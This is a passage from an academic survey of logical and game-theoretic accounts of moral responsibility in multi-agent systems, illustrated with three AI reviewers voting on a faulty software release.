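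Even when the actions are independent, an agent can contribute to an outcome without being at fault for it. In the vase case, agent b only stood still, yet it contributed as much as a. If both agents had been ordered to leave the table alone, only a would have disobeyed. We need the obligations as well as the minimal groups to conclude that only a would be at fault.

Duijf (2023), in *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility*, separates these questions. His logic has one operator for "agent i causally contributes to p", which he bases on stit logic and the NESS test, and another for "agent i promotes p", which in cases with known probabilities means that no other option open to i would make p more likely. The two operators make it possible to state what a theory of moral responsibility requires besides a causal contribution. For example, Duijf represents the theory of Matthew Braham and Martin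 van Hees as holding an agent responsible for p if and only if

- the agent causally contributes to p;
- the agent does not promote its own non-contribution to p.

An agent that contributed to an outcome therefore escapes responsibility if it chose the option that made its contribution least likely. Suppose b has good reason to think that a will leave the table alone with probability 0.9. The vase then falls with probability 0.1 if b stands still and 0.9 if b lifts. Both agents contribute whenever the vase falls, so standing still minimises b's chance of contributing. If b stands still and a lifts, b has contributed to the fall but is not responsible for it on this theory.

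The reviewers have no such excuse for approving. A reviewer can always reduce its chance of contributing to shipping the release to zero by blocking. If each reviewer thought the others might vote either way, blocking was a better option for all those who contributed in profile 1. Determining how much of the responsibility each should bear still requires a numerical measure.

### Groups whose members help each other

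Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, objects that logics of action go to one of two extremes. In some, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that contains it. In others, including strict joint agency, no larger group does. At the door, for instance, Δ rules out the trio because two agents would have been enough, although all three pushed. Neither extreme fits how we think about a criminal gang, where the whole gang, one part of it or several parts of it might be responsible for a crime.

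His alternative starts from how members help each other. A cohesion network for a group of at least two agents consists of smaller, non-empty parts of the group and arrows between these parts. An arrow from one part to another means that the first helps the second. Every member of the group must belong to a part at one end of an arrow. In the logic, part C helps part D to achieve p if

- D tries to bring about p;
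- C brings it about that if D tries, then p is true.

A group cohesively brings about p if, for at least one of the networks a system designer allows for that group, all the help the arrows require takes place.

Troquard models three people lifting a piano, for example, as a network with three arrows, one from each person to the other two. The three lift the piano together if and only if each of them tries to lift it and each brings it about that it goes up if the other two try. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Lucy is supposed to hold a football steady while Charlie Brown kicks it. Charlie tries, but Lucy usually pulls the ball away, so she doesn't bring it about that he kicks it if he tries. In one strip from 1952, she holds the ball too tightly instead. In both cases he fails because she doesn't help him, whether or not she meant any harm.

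To apply the logic to the reviewers, suppose that approving counts as trying to ship the release, and that a vote brings about a result if it guarantees that result and the result was avoidable. In profile 1, a's approval guarantees that the release ships if b also tries to ship it. So a helps b, and by the same reasoning b helps c. These two arrows include all three reviewers, so if the designer allows every possible network, the trio cohesively ships the release, as does each pair. In profile 2, a and b still cohesively ship the release as a pair, but c neither tries to ship it nor helps anyone who does. Responsibility therefore extends from the pair to the trio when c approves but not when c blocks, which is the kind of middle course Troquard wanted.

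But the verdict on the trio depends on which networks the designer allows. If the only network allowed for three agents is the one for the piano, a must bring it about that the release ships if b and c both try. But two approvals are enough to ship it however a votes, so a does not bring this about. The trio then no longer ships the release cohesively in profile 1, though it would if the company required three approvals. Troquard accepts that a designer has to choose a class of networks that suits the application. The company would therefore have to specify which patterns of help make each group responsible as a unit. It should do this before an incident, because anyone choosing the networks afterwards could pick them to reach a particular verdict.

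The designer must also decide what counts as trying. The logic takes attempts and individual actions as given, and treats a group as trying if each of its members tries, which Troquard admits is arguably too simple. With these assumptions, the logic reduces every statement about a group to statements about individuals. Arrows connect only smaller parts of a group, so we can keep replacing groups with their parts until only single agents remain. An algorithm can then check whether the statement is a theorem. This doesn't conflict with the proof that individual agency alone cannot define group agency, because Troquard's language also describes what the members try to do.

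The logic is less useful for accidents because it requires an attempt. Neither agent at the table tries to break the vase, so no group cohesively breaks it, even though {a, b} satisfies both Δ and Γ. The reviewers may also have tried to ship a release without trying to ship a faulty one. When no agent was aiming at the failure, the company would do better to identify the contributors from the minimal groups, then use cohesion networks to determine whether they were working together.

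## Which agents could have prevented the outcome

When all three reviewers in the constructed example approve the faulty release, each contributes to shipping it, but none could have stopped it alone. Many recent papers on AI define responsibility by the power to prevent an outcome, which is different from contributing to it.

### Preventing and guaranteeing

An agent has counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did. A group has it if its members had a joint strategy of this kind. When everyone acts at once, a strategy is just one action per member, and the "sees to it" operator is enough to state the condition:

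G is counterfactually responsible for p at a profile if p is true there and [G]¬p is true at some profile.

By contrast, G guaranteed p only if [G]p is true at the profile that occurred. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which 15 kg of pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river. Two factories, A and B, each dump all the pollutant they hold. The table compares three versions of this example.

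| Held by A and B | Fish die if | Who guaranteed the death | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | A dumps | A | A |
| 10 kg each | both dump | only the pair | A, and also B |
| 20 kg each | either dumps | A, and also B | only the pair |

When each factory holds 10 kg, neither alone guarantees the death, but either could have prevented it by holding back. When each holds 20 kg, each guarantees the death on its own, so neither could have prevented it.

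An agent that could have prevented an outcome is not necessarily at fault. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a driver who braked at a yellow light and whose car was then hit from behind by a lorry. He would have avoided the collision by driving on, but the lorry driver could not have avoided it by braking because the lorry was too heavy. Only the car's driver is therefore counterfactually responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law.

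If the reviewers vote simultaneously, no single reviewer could have prevented the release, but any pair could have by both blocking. A pair's power to prevent the release doesn't depend on how anyone voted, so the same three pairs are responsible in every profile where the release ships. In profile 2, where a and b approve and c blocks, two of these pairs include c, even though c blocked. By contrast, the minimal group whose actions guaranteed the outcome in profile 2 contains only a and b.

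A company that looked only at the power to prevent the release would therefore treat c the same as a and b. It could avoid this by checking which members of each pair failed to do their part of the action that would have prevented the release. In the pair of a and c, only a failed to do its part.

Counterfactual responsibility is also stricter than the simple rule that a reviewer is responsible if changing only its vote would have prevented the release. Reviewer a satisfies that rule in profile 2, but only because c happened to block, and a could not count on that.

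### Gaps and diffusion

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses "responsibility gap" for an outcome for which no individual is responsible. It distinguishes this from another use of the term, for cases where the agent that made the decision is not the kind of thing that can be responsible, which is how many people think of AI systems. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) includes weaker cases, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, in which some individuals are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm.

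The opposite of a gap is diffusion, in which more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. The factories with 20 kg each leave a gap, and those with 10 kg each produce diffusion. Diffusion can be harmful even though it gives the victims more people to blame, because each responsible party can blame the other and may leave it to the other to act.

The same procedure can leave several agents responsible or none, depending on the outcome. Naumov and Tao describe the procedure for launching Minuteman missiles, in which the President gives the order and two officers must then turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. If the President gives the order and one officer does not turn the key, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody alone could have guaranteed a launch.

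When no single agent could have prevented an outcome, obligations can help identify who failed. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) describes two robots that must lift packages together, so neither can guarantee the lift alone. If only one tries, the paper's logic can attribute the failure to the other, because it uses a record of what each robot attempted as well as what succeeded.

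The reviewers' simultaneous vote leaves a responsibility gap whenever a faulty release ships. In a similar case from Naumov and Tao, a dean can decide a question alone or refer it to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. No committee member is individually responsible, but the dean always is, because the dean could have decided the other way. If an engineer at the software company could either decide on a release alone or refer it to the reviewers, the engineer would be responsible for every faulty release the reviewers shipped.

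### Voting in order

When agents act in turn and each sees what the earlier ones did, later agents have powers they would otherwise lack. An agent is then responsible for a bad outcome if, given the earlier actions, it had an action that would have prevented it whatever the later agents did.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate the effect with a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each picks a red, white or blue costume, and the judges disqualify the team unless Ann's costume matches at least one of the men's. If they choose independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible for a disqualification and there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a disqualification and there is diffusion of responsibility.

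Having agents act in turn does not always close a gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If the board votes first and refuses, the governor can no longer help, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency by supporting it, because the governor could still have refused. Acting in turn also cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because a strategy that works whatever the others do still works when they take turns.

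Suppose the reviewers now vote publicly in the order a, b, c. The four profiles in which the faulty release ships give three different results.

| Profile | Votes in order | Who could have prevented shipping alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve, approve, approve | nobody | gap |
| 2 | approve, approve, block | nobody | gap |
| 3 | approve, block, approve | c | one responsible agent |
| 4 | block, approve, approve | b, and also c | diffusion |

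Reviewer a can never guarantee an outcome, because two votes are still to come. If a and b both approve, c can no longer stop the release. If one approves and the other blocks, c decides the outcome. In profile 4, b could have stopped the release by adding a second block, and c could still have stopped it after b approved. In profile 3, a is not responsible even though it approved, because c had the last chance to stop the release.

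The order makes this difference only if the later voters can see the earlier votes. In Naumov and Tao's example of drawing straws, Bob could have avoided the long straw by picking the other one, but he did not know which was which. Blaming him would be odd, so they require that an agent also know which of its strategies would prevent the outcome. If c votes last without seeing the other votes, it does not know whether voting to block would stop the release, and the gap returns. The company therefore has to record what each reviewer could see as well as when it voted.

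### Procedures that avoid both

An agent is a dictator at some point in a procedure if, from there, the agent can force any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every path through it passes through a point where some agent is a dictator, though the agent may differ between paths. Naumov and Tao prove that a yes-or-no procedure in which everyone knows all the earlier actions has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The reviewers' public vote is not an elected dictatorship, because no one is ever a dictator if a and b both approve.

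Avoiding diffusion has a similar drawback when agents take turns. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that every turn-taking procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and that with only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. (A majority vote by paper ballot has no dictator and no diffusion, but only because none of the voters is responsible.) An elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill or override a veto, so it is a dictator if we treat it as one agent. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made the bill law.

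These theorems require responsibility for every outcome, good or bad. Jiang and Naumov ask only who is responsible when the outcome is unacceptable. Their proof includes a test for whether every unacceptable outcome has exactly one responsible agent:

1. Go through the agents in order until one of them has an action that guarantees an acceptable outcome.
2. Check that whichever action this agent takes, nothing the later agents do can change whether the outcome is acceptable. Otherwise, a later agent could share responsibility for a violation.
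3. Check that every path reaches such an agent. Otherwise, a violation could occur with nobody responsible.

The company could pass this test by letting a choose whether b or c decides alone. Whenever a faulty release shipped, the reviewer that a chose would be the only one responsible. But the company would lose the protection of a second approval, and a would never be responsible, however carelessly it chose.

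The test is easy to run with three reviewers. With 40 agents who have two options each, the table of profiles has over a trillion rows, although a short formula may still describe which outcomes are acceptable. Jiang and Naumov study how hard it is to check such a formula. Ruling out gaps means showing that for all unacceptable profiles, some agent had an action that would have led to an acceptable outcome for all later actions. Problems with this "all, some, all" pattern form a class called Π₃, and ruling out gaps is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Ruling out diffusion needs only the pattern "all, some" and is Π₂-complete. Ruling out both is also Π₂-complete, because the simpler test above suffices, so it is in a lower class than ruling out gaps alone. Jiang and Naumov conclude that no efficient general procedure can verify either property.

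### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

If nobody could have prevented an outcome, someone may still have been able to ensure that somebody would be responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. In their example, a conference's programme committee member who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, no member is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible member.

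In the reviewers' public vote, the gap consists of the two profiles in which a and b both approve. Reviewer a could have avoided the gap by blocking, because b and c would both have been responsible if the release had then shipped. Reviewer b could also have avoided it by blocking after a's approval, because c would then have had the deciding vote. Therefore a and b, but not c, are second-order responsible in profiles 1 and 2.

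The definition extends to third and higher orders, each covering the gap that the lower orders leave. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in order, and at least one profile is acceptable, responsibility up to order n always closes the gap. The proof starts from an acceptable profile and works backwards:

1. If only the last agent departs from the acceptable profile and a violation results, that agent could have prevented it, so it is first-order responsible.
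2. If the departure begins with the second-to-last agent, that agent could have kept to the acceptable profile. Any later violation would then have had a first-order responsible agent. So if nobody is first-order responsible for the actual violation, the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible.
3. Repeating the step back to the first agent raises the order by at most one each time, so it never exceeds n.

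The example of three factories with 20 kg each, acting in the order A, B, C, requires all three orders of responsibility. If only C dumps, C is first-order responsible. If B is the first to dump, B is second-order responsible, and if A dumps, A is third-order responsible. The reviewer example requires only two orders. An earlier bound by Shi, for games in which agents may act repeatedly, would have guaranteed only that seven orders are enough for the reviewers. Checking whether responsibility up to order d is enough is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so the general problem gets harder with each further order.

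Jiang and Naumov recommend higher-order responsibility over group responsibility because it avoids diffusion. In the factory example, if A holds back and B and C dump, the smallest group that could have saved the fish is B and C, but only B is second-order responsible. Diffusion remains in the reviewer example, where a and b share second-order responsibility. Higher-order responsibility also changes what an agent is responsible for. Reviewer a approved a faulty release, and criticizing a for failing to leave someone else in a position to take the blame seems roundabout.

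### Peer oversight

A designer may want several agents to be responsible, so that each can stop a mistake by the others. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026), a procedure ensures k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one rogue agent cannot cause harm unless another agent fails to use its power to prevent it.

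In the paper's example, six factories on three lakes act in order. Each must dump one load into one of the two lakes it can reach, and four loads in a lake kill its fish. If one AI agent controls all six factories, only that agent can be responsible. If instead one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can put one load into each lake. Only two of the other agent's factories can reach any given lake, so no lake would then receive more than three loads. Each agent could therefore have prevented any harm that occurs.

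Mohsen and Naumov prove that if reassigning control over the decisions in a procedure can achieve k-oversight, then k agents are enough to achieve it. They also give an algorithm that finds such an assignment, or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the procedure. This is consistent with the hardness results because the input here is a list of every decision point rather than a short formula.

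For the reviewers' public vote, the algorithm gives two-oversight with two agents, x and y. Agent x casts the first vote. If x blocks, it also casts the second vote, and y casts the third. If x approves, y casts both remaining votes. Agent x can prevent the release by blocking twice, and y can prevent it by blocking whenever it votes. No assignment can do better, because two approvals guarantee the release and each approval can take away at most one agent's power to prevent it.

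In effect, x and y each have a veto, and the company could get the same result by requiring approval from two reviewers. This guards against unsound releases, but if x vetoes a sound one, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the delay, because neither agent alone could have guaranteed that the release would ship.

### The dispute over responsibility voids

Philosophers also call gaps in collective decisions responsibility voids, and they disagree about how common these voids are. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) presents the standard case, in which a committee decides whether to interview a job candidate. Its three members vote separately on whether the candidate is good at research, at teaching and at administration, and the committee invites anyone who wins a majority on all three. Each member votes no on a different criterion, so every criterion passes two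 to one and the committee invites a candidate whom all three members consider unsuitable. Philip Pettit concluded from a case like this that a group decision can leave no individual responsible.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called such conclusions "too quick". According to Duijf and Van De Putte, Braham and van Hees later replied that each member could have voted no on all three criteria, which would have been the best way to avoid the invitation. If members may vote untruthfully, all three are responsible.

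Duijf and Van De Putte accept this reply for Pettit's procedure but show that other procedures based on criteria can produce voids even when untruthful votes are allowed. They prove that a procedure has no voids if its rule for turning the group's opinions into a decision is monotonic, roughly meaning that each criterion always counts in the same direction. The reviewers' majority vote on a single question is monotonic, so it has no voids in this sense.

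Yet the same vote leaves a gap under counterfactual responsibility. The disagreement comes from two readings of "could have done otherwise." On the first, an agent had an action that would have guaranteed a different outcome. On the second, the agent had an action that would have done more to avoid the actual outcome. Mohsen and Naumov illustrate the second reading with three agents who vote unanimously to kill a cat. No agent could have saved the cat alone, and none guaranteed its death, but each failed to make a best effort to save it, defined as an action that no other action dominates. On this reading, the reviewers responsible for a faulty release are exactly those who violated Horty's dominance ought.

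Some responsibility voids remain even on the best-effort reading. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place and went to different ones. Neither had an option that would have made them less likely to miss each other. Angela and Bob are in the same position in the same-method rescue if they have no plan.

Braham and van Hees also prove that a large class of procedures without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. Suppose three candidates tie in a hiring committee's vote, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment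 of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

### Frankfurt's objection

Counterfactual responsibility is based on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 in order to reject it, though papers on AI often credit it to him. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will force him to if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible.

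We can adapt the case to the reviewers' public vote. Suppose a has approved, b has blocked, and an operator has installed a hidden control that would turn a block by c into an approval. Reviewer c approves after its own review, so the control does nothing. Because of the control, c could not have prevented the release and is not counterfactually responsible, but its vote was just as careless as it would have been without the control. Redundant votes have a similar effect in profile 1, where the approvals of b and c leave a unable to change the result, as Black's presence does for Jones.

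Defenders of the principle, including David Widerker and Robert Kane, reply with a dilemma about the sign that Black watches for. If the sign settles in advance what Jones will decide, anyone who thinks that responsibility requires an undetermined choice will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise. This reply hardly applies to software reviewers, because it depends on a kind of free choice that few programs would make.

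Another reply is that the agent must have been able to act differently, even if the outcome would have been the same. Braham and van Hees, citing Michael Otsuka and others in support, require only that the agent could have avoided causally contributing. If c had voted to block, the control would have produced the approval, and the operator who installed it would have contributed in c's place. John Martin Fischer has criticised this approach, and a common complaint is that the remaining alternative is too slight to make anyone responsible. That complaint has some force in Jones's case, since his only alternative might have been to show a sign of hesitation. It has much less force in c's case, because c's alternative was to cast the vote that the release policy required. To apply this reply, the company needs a log that records the vote c cast separately from the vote the system counted.

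## Degrees of responsibility and of blame

The tests for contributing to an outcome and for having the power to prevent it classify each reviewer as either responsible or not. If all three reviewers in the constructed example approve the faulty release, the test for contributing selects all of them and the test for the power to prevent it selects none. A numerical degree of responsibility can capture the intuition that each approval mattered, but less than it would have if only two reviewers had approved. Neither test can express this difference.

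### How far an agent was from making the difference

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare two elections with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters on the winning side could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, none could have, although every vote helped. Their measure counts how many other things would have to change before one agent's action made the difference:

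degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of such changes. After these changes, the outcome must still occur if the agent acts as it did, and must not occur if the agent acts otherwise. If no changes achieve this, the degree is 0. At 6–5, k is 0, so each winning voter has degree 1. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one vote decides the election, so each voter has degree 1/6.

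In profile 1, where all three reviewers approve, a's vote becomes decisive once either b or c switches to blocking. So k is 1, and each reviewer has degree 1/2. In profile 2, where only a and b approve, each of them has degree 1 and c has degree 0. In general, if n reviewers approve and the company requires q approvals, each approver has degree 1/(n − q + 1).

The measure also applies to good outcomes. If all three reviewers block, each has degree 1/2 for holding the release back, so it would still have been held back if one of them had made a mistake. If only b and c block, each has degree 1, so a mistake by either would have let the release ship. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance, since a system is fragile if any one component has a high degree. The company could use the degree to spot near misses.

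The degree of responsibility is less convincing as a measure of guilt. Reviewer a's degree falls from 1 to 1/2 if c is careless too. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility often does not shrink when another also caused the injury. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Still, the measure partly matches how people judge groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments in which it predicted people's judgements of individuals in groups better than a simple counterfactual model did. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) mentions later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways there are to make the agent's action decisive.

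### Dividing one total into shares

The degrees add up to 3/2 in profile 1 and 2 in profile 2. This is not a mistake, because they are not shares of anything. But a company that wants to divide the cost of a faulty release needs shares that add up to 1. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, provides them:

1. Put the three reviewers in one of their six possible orders, and fix their actual votes one at a time.
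2. Assign the whole outcome to the reviewer whose vote completes the guarantee that the release ships.
3. Average the results over all six orders.

If all three approve, the second reviewer in the order completes the guarantee. Each reviewer is second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. If only a and b approve, whichever of them comes later completes it, so each has a share of 1/2.

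| Votes of a, b, c | Degrees of responsibility | Sum | Shapley shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve, approve, approve | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| approve, approve, block | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern describe a case where the two measures differ more sharply. A voter on the winning side has degree 1 whether the vote was 1–0 or 100–99, even though the voter in the larger election could fairly say that many others were involved. The voter's Shapley share is 1 in the first election and 1/100 in the second. The degree is therefore better for finding votes on which a result depended, and the Shapley share is better for dividing a bill. Neither measures how often an agent misbehaves, which Kharraz and colleagues do by counting the violations each party causes over a whole interaction.

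### Blame depends on what the agent believed

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected its action to have, given its beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks every rifle is equally likely to be the one with live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

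Suppose reviewer a knows the release is faulty and approves it, believing that b and c will each independently approve with probability 1/2.

| Votes of b and c | Probability | a's degree if it approves |
|---|---|---|
| both approve | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| exactly one approves | 1/2 | 1 |
| both block | 1/4 | 0 |

The degree of blame is 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/8. If a had thought the release only 10% likely to be faulty, and this had not changed how it expected the others to vote, its blame for shipping a faulty release would be a tenth of 5/8, or 1/16.

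An agent's actual beliefs are not always the right ones for assessing blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. Given the doctor's own beliefs, the blame for a patient's death is 0. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known and measured the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. Different legal theories use what the agent believed beforehand, what it should have believed, or what it believes afterwards. The company would have to choose one of these before deciding whether a tampered test report excuses reviewer b.

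### Blaming a group and dividing the blame

Another definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, bases an agent's blame on how much less likely it thought the outcome would have been if it had acted differently, and reduces the blame if the alternative was costly. An agent's belief that everyone else will misbehave can therefore remove its blame altogether. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies this definition to 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each thinks his own choice will make no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out, yet each has almost no blame.

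Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group:

group blameworthiness = reduction in the outcome's probability × (N − extra cost)/N.

The reduction compares what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating. The extra cost includes the cost of coordinating, and N determines how much weight costs carry. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value given by any available alternative. The fishermen are very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines, but hardly to blame if the cost of coordinating was too high, as it might be if they share no language.

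They then divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members under three requirements. The shares must add up to the total, renaming the agents must not change the result, and an agent that adds more to the blameworthiness of every group must not receive less. H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem shows that only the Shapley value meets all three. The philosopher David Cooper would probably reject the first requirement. He compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of its ingredients, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. If Cooper is right, a share of 1/3 may still be a fair way to divide a bill, but it doesn't measure a part of the blame that the agent already had.

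Friedenberg and Halpern calculate the results for a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone wants. Five members vote no. In the baseline case, a member who votes no believes that each colleague has a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believes that n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. The other rows each change one assumption.

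| Change from the baseline | Group's blameworthiness | Member's part |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| pressure adds 3n points instead of 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| colleagues start with a 40% chance | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| she votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the third row, the group is less to blame because it could have done less, but the member's share of the blame rises because her vote matters more when pressure is weak. In the last row, even a member who voted for the bill bears some blame, since she could have helped persuade the others.

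The same could happen to reviewer c in profile 2. Suppose everyone knew how the three intended to vote, and a and b could each have blocked with no downside. If the reviewers had no contact, the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But if c could easily have persuaded a or b to block, each reviewer alone could have stopped the release, and all three shares are 1/3. So c's blame for staying silent depends on whether the company gave it a way to warn the others.

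Friedenberg and Halpern doubt that there is a clear notion of a group's beliefs. They allow using either one member's beliefs or what a reasonable agent would believe, as long as the choice is explicit.

### Chance, and agents that expect to be held responsible

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley division to agents whose actions have uncertain results. Under its version of the NESS test, an agent is responsible if it was needed in some group whose strategies guarantee the outcome. The paper gives every group A a value equal to the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside A could have achieved while A's members kept to their actual strategies. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley share of these values.

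In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Braking would fail to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Lowest possible crash probability |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| car 1 only | 0.6 |
| car 2 only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1's failure to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the probability of a crash if we count it first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if we count it second, so its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a degree of 0.24. Car 1 is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The degrees add up to 0.88 rather than 1, because a crash had probability 0.12 even if both cars braked, and nobody is responsible for that part.

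Mu and Najib prove that the degrees add up to the avoidable part of the probability, that agents with identical contributions have equal degrees, and that an agent that contributes nothing has degree 0. They also state that an agent's degree cannot fall when a broader, avoidable outcome replaces a narrower one, but this is false. If a and b both approve, each has degree 1/2 for "a and b both approve", but b has degree 0 for the broader outcome "a approves".

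Mu and Najib then let agents take responsibility into account when choosing their strategies. An agent's utility is its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ is the weight on responsibility. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. For outcomes that consist of reaching or avoiding certain states, they show how to compute such equilibria using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Their numerical example is unreliable because its formula implies that the cars never crash if neither brakes. The reviewers can illustrate the idea instead.

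Suppose the reviewers know that the release is faulty, and each gains 1 from approving because approvals save time. If all three approve, each has utility 1 − λ/3. A reviewer that switches to blocking has utility 0, so nobody gains by switching unless the weight λ is greater than 3. If only two approve, each has utility 1 − λ/2 and gains by switching if λ is greater than 2. Setting λ to 2.5 therefore deters two careless reviewers but not three. To deter n careless reviewers, λ must exceed n. Dividing responsibility fairly after the event can therefore weaken the incentive to act well beforehand. A fixed penalty for breaking the individual obligation to block avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many others break theirs.

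### Acting knowingly and intentionally

Chockler and Halpern's measures take beliefs into account but largely leave out intentions. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) adds operators for knowledge and intention to stit logic and uses three categories that Jan Broersen distinguished. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally.

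Suppose the company needed only one approval, so that any reviewer could see to it that the faulty release ships. A reviewer that sees the fault and approves anyway ships the release knowingly, and if it approves in order to harm the customer, it also ships the release intentionally. Reviewer b, misled by a tampered test report, ships it unwittingly. Each category also has a passive form, in which an agent lets something happen that it could to some extent have prevented.

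In this logic, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. It can know that something will happen only if its own action guarantees it. Under the two-approval rule, no single approval guarantees that the release ships, so no reviewer knowingly ships it, even if all three saw the fault. Each does knowingly approve a faulty release, so the company should ask about the approval instead.

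Knowledge also limits what an agent can do on purpose. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) contrasts being able to see to something with Broersen's stronger notion, in which the agent can know that it is seeing to it. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses a puzzle of Horty's that shows the difference. An agent wins €10 if it correctly guesses which way up a hidden coin lies, and nothing if it guesses wrongly or refuses to bet. As when Bob drew straws, one choice is sure to succeed, but the agent does not know which.

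Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by distinguishing objective from subjective obligations. An agent's objective obligations depend on the actual situation, so this agent ought to win. Its subjective obligations depend on how its actions compare across all the situations it cannot tell apart, so it ought to bet but has no subjective obligation to win. An agent has an excuse if it fails an objective obligation only because it lacked the necessary knowledge.

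Obligations based on belief and expected utility can differ from both objective and subjective ones. In the case of the anaesthetist with the mistaken chart, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen find that she objectively ought to withhold the drug, because the patient has eaten. Subjectively she has no obligation either way, because she does not know whether the patient has eaten. Given her beliefs, she ought to give it. Their logic can also express what she would have believed if she had learned that the patient had eaten. Similarly, if b would have approved even with the correct test report, the tampering does little to explain b's approval, which weakens b's excuse.

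### What could stand for a language model's belief?

Calculating blame requires the probabilities that the agent assigned before it acted. If reviewer b is a language model, the company could ask it before the vote how likely the release is to be faulty. This is simple, but the number b states may have little connection to what determines its vote. Asking after the incident would be worse, because the answer could reflect what b has learned since.

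The company could instead run b many times on the same input. If b reports a fault in 30 of 100 runs, we could treat 0.3 as its probability of a fault. But this measures how much b's output varies, and a model that reports no fault every time may be consistently wrong. Showing that b is good at assigning blame to others would not help either, because those judgements are different from its beliefs about its own task. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies how language models make such judgements about others.

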